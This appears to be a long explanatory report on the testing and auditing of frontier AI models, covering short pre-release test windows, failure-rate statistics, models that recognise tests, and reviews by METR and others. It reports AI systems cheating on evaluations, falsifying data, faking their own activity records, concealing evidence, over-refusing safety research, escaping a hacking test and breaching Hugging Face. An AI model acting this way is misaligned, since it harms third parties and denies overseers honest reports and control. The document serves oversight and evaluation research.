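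Testers may also be unable to make full use of their access time. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits, so they can't run large experiments. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its Astra assessment to fit the five business days it had agreed to, and then got only four.

Testers given one to three weeks can mostly find only obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They run the tests they already have and usually lack time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. This is a serious limitation when a model does something new, because existing tests are designed to find problems that somebody has already thought of.

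Longer testing can delay a release and takes up staff time at the company. A version that goes to testers 20 business days early may also differ more from the one the public gets. But the testing periods seem to be short mainly because companies can set them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. They can also decide not to invite a tester. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute's pre-release testing.

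### What "no problem found" means in numbers

Suppose a tester puts a model through 300 independent trials and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, for example. At a failure rate of 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

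Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives about −3 on the right and, for small p, about −np on the left, so p is about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
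|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | About 0.0001% | 1 |

To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. That's feasible for a short question whose answer software can mark, but not for a task that takes a model hours, especially if the tester has only three days and a shared connection.

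Apollo's work on Astra shows how easily a small test could miss a real fault. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, Apollo would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification in 300 runs. It would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the uses that people care about. Apollo ran the same task another 20,000 times with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no data. By the rule, its rate under that prompt is probably below 0.015%. But the rate was at least ten times higher under the original prompt, which differed only in leaving out that explanation.

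Changing the scenario can change the result far more. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very difficult hacking problems and placed a tempting target nearby that they were supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never attacked it. In the UK institute's test, Astra worked on a hard hacking exercise with internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs. In some of the simulations, it wrote malicious code for an outside software project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions were more explicit that the internet was off limits, it still went out of bounds in 2 of 500 runs.

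Both tests checked whether Astra would attack something outside its assignment, and a reader who saw only OpenAI's test would have been much too confident. OpenAI says in the system card that observing no attacks doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

Tests can also overstate how often a model fails. Testers often choose scenarios because earlier models did badly on them, so the failure rate in a test may be far higher than in ordinary use. A clean result on 300 deliberately difficult scenarios is therefore more reassuring than a clean result on 300 ordinary ones. Nobody knows how much more, because nobody knows how often the difficult scenarios come up in ordinary use.

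### Models that recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does outside one. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently because their software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI model could do the same without being programmed to, because a capable model can often tell from the details of a scenario that someone made it up.

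Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on the 26th, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's real inclinations without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. It co-wrote a statement for the system card saying that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model, meaning roughly whether the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

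That was useful to publish. Apollo could have truthfully reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, and many readers would have taken that as a pass.

The UK institute, which had its three working days at about the same time, did report results. It found no attempts by Opus 4.6 to sabotage safety research, and the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests when asked directly. Asked which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Shown a single test conversation, it recognised the test 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. Anthropic also found in its own work that the newer model was better at spotting tests but mentioned them less often.

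Apollo found high levels of remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning, while the institute found few in the same model. They used different scenarios, and perhaps different checkpoints, so the rate probably depends a good deal on the test. Counting these remarks will also miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested, because fewer trials count. Suppose a model recognises the test in half of 300 trials and behaves well in those only because it is being watched. Only the other 150 are informative, so the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%. If it recognises the test in all 300, the tester has learned nothing about what it does when unobserved. If the model doesn't reveal which trials it recognised, the tester can't correct for this.

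Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is behaving well because of it. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by making clear that high scores might lead the developer to remove abilities from the model or block its release. GPT-5.5 showed signs of test-awareness in 52% of these samples but still answered correctly. Apollo was more cautious about Astra, which remarked on being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Given that and the short testing period, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

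The UK institute faced the reverse problem when Astra misbehaved. The model's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it treated the environment as simulated. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then took actions outside their assignments. A model that misbehaves only when it treats its environment as a test could therefore still do harm if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

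A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

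### Models that cheat: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how cheating affects a measurement. METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, a version without safeguards, access to the model's visible reasoning, and some internal information, which is more than evaluators usually get.

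METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed information about the secret tests METR used to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

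METR usually marks cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because some of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. According to OpenAI's playbook, cheating had already pushed METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 to about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after people reviewed the runs.

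When a model cheats on a task, there is no obviously right way to score the attempt. Marking it as a failure can understate the model's ability, since the model may also be able to do the task honestly, but marking it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

METR still concluded that Sol wasn't significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and so couldn't fully automate AI research. Because the independent measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but those scores came from OpenAI, the company being tested.

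METR also found some reassurance in the misbehaviour. Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI had shared other incidents that its internal monitoring caught, including attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these problems, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. A future model that behaved much better could therefore worry METR more, because it might have learned to evade detection. METR says an ordinary pre-deployment test cannot settle whether a model is doing this, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

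The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that monitoring that catches clumsy misbehaviour would also catch skilled misbehaviour. Still, the incidents OpenAI shared are evidence about its monitoring, and METR would not have learned of them by testing the model alone.

### Is it security theater?

In 2024 critics warned that red-teaming could become "security theater", meaning visible precautions that do little to protect people. Companies used the term "red-teaming" for very different exercises, and often didn't make clear what the red team had tried or what had happened to its findings. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and many other researchers feared that lawmakers and executives were relying too much on safety tests that nobody had developed yet.

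Reports have improved since then. In the Astra system card, Apollo and the UK institute report what they tested, how often the model failed, and why the results might mislead. The critics still have a reasonable objection to the less detailed reports, and to any company that presents three days of work as settling whether a model is safe. Even the developers' own Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments can't replace a company's internal safety processes.

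The best reply to the critics is that the tests find faults and companies fix some of them. In one audit, the UK institute found that Claude models often refused to help with safety research, sometimes citing ethical concerns about work such as making models less aware of tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused in 62% of interactions and Opus 4.5 in 60%. Anthropic built its own narrower test for this kind of refusal. When the institute later tested Opus 4.6, the rate had dropped to 26%, although the model still refused safety research more often than the same tasks presented as general research. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier testing.

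The refusal fault persisted through two releases before it improved, as one would expect when testers get a few days just before a launch. Their findings may come too late to change the tested model much and may do more to improve the next one. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before release, as happened at Hugging Face.

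## What does an audit of a company's safety claims add?

A developer can sell a well-tested model while running a riskier one inside the company, and outsiders who test only the public model won't find out. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. Their January 2026 paper therefore proposes auditing the whole company, including its models.

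### From the model to the company

Abstraction errors can happen in several ways. An audit of a developer's main product may not cover its research models, previews for partners, or internal tools with wider permissions than the public version. The developer may also change a system after the audit, and even a new tool or a looser filter can matter a lot. Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe when combined. A company can also protect its product well but store its model files badly. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, and a thief with the model files could run the model without the safeguards that outsiders had tested.

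Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. A company that can't account for its computing power may have run a large training project without telling the auditors. Governance covers who can stop a release, who wrote the safety documents and what pressure they were under. If staff say in interviews that people habitually cut corners, the auditors know to trust the documents less.

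Auditors also need claims to check, and developers have started to supply them in risk reports, which are written arguments that the risk from a company's models is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, organises its section on misaligned models around eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has considered the threats thoroughly enough. A system card mostly gives test results and leaves readers to interpret them, but an outsider can go through a risk report claim by claim and judge whether the evidence supports each one.

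### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Each describes how confident the auditors can be and what they still have to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could catch | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its visible reasoning, safeguards on and off, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
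| 2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of model internals, full safety documents, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models, training data, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting, large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
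| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, staff and sites at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

The biggest practical change comes between levels 1 and 2. Level 1 auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while level 2 auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they might report that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules.

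Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than about a year behind the best. For the most advanced developers, they recommend level 2 as a near-term goal, which they thought would be feasible by early to mid-2026 with investment in protecting company secrets and standardising methods. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 with much more investment, but they were very unsure about both.

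Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. Even level 3 wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the company would take any chance to deceive its auditors. They designed level 4 for that kind of distrust, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

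### October 2025: the first review

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented attempts at this kind of work so far. They are closer to level 1 than level 2, because METR mostly worked from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging something on their own initiative in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including leaks and poisoned training data, and gave three reasons to doubt all of them: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

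METR saw the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its own danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of the assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, and that METR knew of any surprising feature that would make the model more capable. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

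The checklist led to the most useful discovery of the review. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's visible reasoning, because reasoning that a company has trained to look harmless is poor evidence that the model is harmless. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have come from an internal miscommunication, which METR could hardly have found by testing the finished model.

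METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory have misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal, though METR thought this unlikely given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. Anthropic revised the report several times, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team said it largely agreed with its reviewers but didn't endorse every concern, and had chosen to publish without waiting for consensus.

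### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

METR did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it had two major criticisms of the argument.

METR had doubts about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. It thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, the same problem that had kept Apollo from giving a formal assessment of the model. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could have missed other problems too. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in exactly the same way.

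The other criticism was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three of the 16 had originally said that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

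The private correspondence sometimes reassured METR and sometimes raised new doubts. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had then done a basic check of those. After hearing this, METR treated the issue as minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said that the model was probably worse at this than reported. That made METR slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

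### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

Two months later, METR was more critical in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI systems could take over research and development. Anthropic said there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of its tests of the model's ability to work independently had become too easy to be informative, so its argument relied mainly on the same 16-person survey.

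By now METR had seen the survey questions and found several problems. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance within three months. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and a heading asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's earlier trials had also made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

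Anthropic had also miscounted the answers of the five employees it followed up with. One never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR removed this objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it published both versions and recommended the original to readers. The updated version still describes the removed objection in an appendix.

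METR also had a broader objection to the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out AI that fully automates research, but AI could speed up research dramatically before that point. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic or at least asked for much more information.

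It had relied on similar evidence in March, when it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is a weakness of the method, because nobody can make that argument about a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic now has such a model, an unreleased system called Model 2 that it has no plans to ship and that it disclosed in its August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Reviews of models that are already public also come too late to stop their release, as happened in all three cases.

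### How METR judged the redactions

An outside reviewer can also say whether the material a company removed from its public report was important. In October 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions by how much they covered, whether the stated reasons were fair, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed small amounts of technical detail, such as how it filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance, but it asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed about the increase in computing used to train Opus 4, because the argument that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than earlier models depended partly on that information. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate.

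The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without helping the public understand the risk much better, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little downside. It also noted that one of the intellectual property redactions contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. In both the March and May reviews, METR didn't judge whether Anthropic should have published the other information it had shared privately.

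Redaction became a much bigger issue in November 2026, when METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

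Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. That argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make it too. METR has seen the material and can help outsiders judge whether the redactions are for safety or for competitive advantage, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement instead of their own.

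### Two reviews of one risk report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report at very different depths. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

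METR had extensive non-public data and the private version of the report when it reviewed the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement probably matters more than the flaws METR found in May, because a company that sets its own warning threshold has an obvious reason to decide that it hasn't reached it.

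### The Frontier Risk Report

All these reviews except the November study of research speed began with a risk argument that Anthropic had written. By November 2025, METR was planning a different programme, which would assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public report on the industry (METR, 2025). It ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

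METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. The exercise didn't depend on whether a model was about to go on sale, so METR could repeat it on a regular schedule.

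METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report. METR had more editorial independence here than in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, because Anthropic could have blocked those reviews.

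METR organised the evidence around means, motive and opportunity. It ran its own benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and combined the results with incidents that companies had reported publicly or privately. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if the work was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgement. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when a task was hard, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded what the user had allowed in order to finish it or seem to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

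METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected the situation to become substantially less reassuring within months as the models improved, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

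METR acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to hold companies to account. A company could leave silently before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

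### Would an audit catch a company that lies?

The obvious objection to these reviews is that the company supplies most of the evidence, so a company willing to lie could probably get a good review. METR concedes much of this. When it published the October 2025 review, it said that it had to assume good faith on many claims and that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the process. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's computing estimates. It had asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time of publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

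A reviewer who starts from a company's own argument can also miss risks that the company left out. METR avoided this fairly well. In May it raised the possibility of dangerous acceleration before full automation. In March it pointed out that Anthropic's case for near-future models also depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had listed that assumption in its 2025 report but not in the one on Opus 4.6. The Frontier Risk Report goes further, because METR chose the question and ran many of the tests itself. But METR still relied on the companies to describe their internal monitoring and provide their most capable models.

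How much an audit adds depends on whether unsafe companies are mostly mistaken or mostly dishonest. Suppose that out of 100 risk reports, 20 contain a serious honest mistake and 2 others contain a serious lie, and that auditors catch 60% of the mistakes and none of the lies. They catch 12 bad reports, and 10 of the 88 that pass are bad, or 11%, compared with 22% without the audit. If instead 2 reports contain mistakes and 20 contain lies, the audit catches only about one, and 21% of those that pass are still bad.

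The errors known so far look like honest mistakes. Anthropic misjudged the pressure on its model's reasoning and miscounted a survey, and it corrected or was expected to correct both. The Next Web reports a more serious error, in which the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on chats with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August. A reviewer who only read a description of the safeguards would very likely have missed it, but checking a sample of the chats might have revealed it. METR hadn't reviewed the chemical and biological weapons sections of the February risk report.

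This record is some evidence that Anthropic isn't hiding much, but it is weaker than it looks because successful lies don't get discovered. It also comes from a period when METR agreed that the risks were low, so Anthropic risked little by reporting honestly. A company that privately thought its best model was dangerous would have far more to lose by admitting it.

Reviews can make lying riskier even if they rarely detect it. A company that gives false written answers risks being exposed by employees who know better. For this reason, METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the checklist answers. METR also asked whether any whistleblowers had come forward about the report, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy.

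Brundage and colleagues would go further at the higher levels. Auditors would add up a company's computing power and compare the total with the training it had declared, so a large secret project would show up as a gap. They would also pick logs at random instead of accepting the company's selection. If a company refused access without a good reason, the paper proposes that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditing standards allow. In METR's pilot, by contrast, a company that didn't want to answer could leave without anyone outside knowing it had taken part.

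## What happens when evaluators work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, two months after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The usual outside checks would probably have missed that breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of it was the work of a research model that the company used only internally and didn't intend to release, so no pre-deployment tester would have received it. OpenAI also didn't know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so a reviewer who relied on the company's documents and answers wouldn't have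 found out. METR's pilot study of the agents that developers use internally had ended in March.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, presents their findings and includes a long account of how they could be wrong.

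OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The team could examine events between 26 June and 13 July and answer seven agreed questions, such as which models took part and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The team agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. Agents also broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the inquiry did not cover those break-ins.

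The team also didn't look at whether the breach was part of a broader pattern. That omission looked more serious in November, when California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Within these limits, the investigators got a lot of evidence. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts, which record everything an agent did and its unedited reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked.

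The return visits improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A reviewer who reads only a company's summary cannot make this check. The third visit also corrected a basic misunderstanding. The team had thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, but it was an agent's name.

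The transcripts were too long for anyone to read them all. They were often many millions of tokens long, and even at one million tokens each, 1,300 of them would come to about a billion words, or more than 30 years of full-time reading for one person. The team therefore used AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors but expect they missed others, and they think a person with enough time would have avoided most of them. They also say the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

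GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of assistant because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

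The records were also open to doubt, because in over 7% of the transcripts, the OpenAI agents under investigation had faked part of the record of their own actions. All the fakes the team found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with over a hundred in the team's private report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from what they mark in the text. They also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected judgement calls they made during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

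METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest level.

The inquiry found, among other things, that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. It provides much less evidence about OpenAI, because the company's own conduct was mostly out of scope. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt acknowledged that the field lacks good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing and aiming for. Longer access would help with that only if evaluators also get better tools for reading the records.

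### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Amodei made his promise in the 12 September essay that called for slower development. The promise complemented that call, since outsiders need some way to check whether a company is being as careful as it says.

Later that month Anthropic announced that it was working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which has other dealings with Anthropic. Reuters reports that the arrangement covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended.

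Under the more detailed terms, which came on 15 October, six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

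Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models, meaning their basic design, remain off limits. Few people would object to the first two exclusions, but the third could matter more. Much monitoring of AI agents relies on reading the reasoning they write out as they work. If a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, that monitoring would catch less, and METR might see the effect without being able to explain it.

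Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, although it could have blocked METR's earlier reviews of its risk reports. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden material, so readers can learn of the dispute. But they still can't see the passage, so if Anthropic replies that the redaction was necessary, they will have to decide which of the two they trust.

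METR's terms are the top tier of a three-tier scheme that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier now, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get the employee-like access. In October METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

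A trial period for new evaluators is sensible, because a leak from inside a frontier developer could do a lot of damage. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the lowest tier that wants to be promoted has a reason to be agreeable while Anthropic still controls what it can publish.

The tiers also affect how much outsiders can learn from an announcement. Anthropic can truthfully say that it works with several independent evaluators, but only METR's terms would let an outsider conclude much from a favourable report, because Anthropic can withhold unfavourable reports written by evaluators in the lowest tier.

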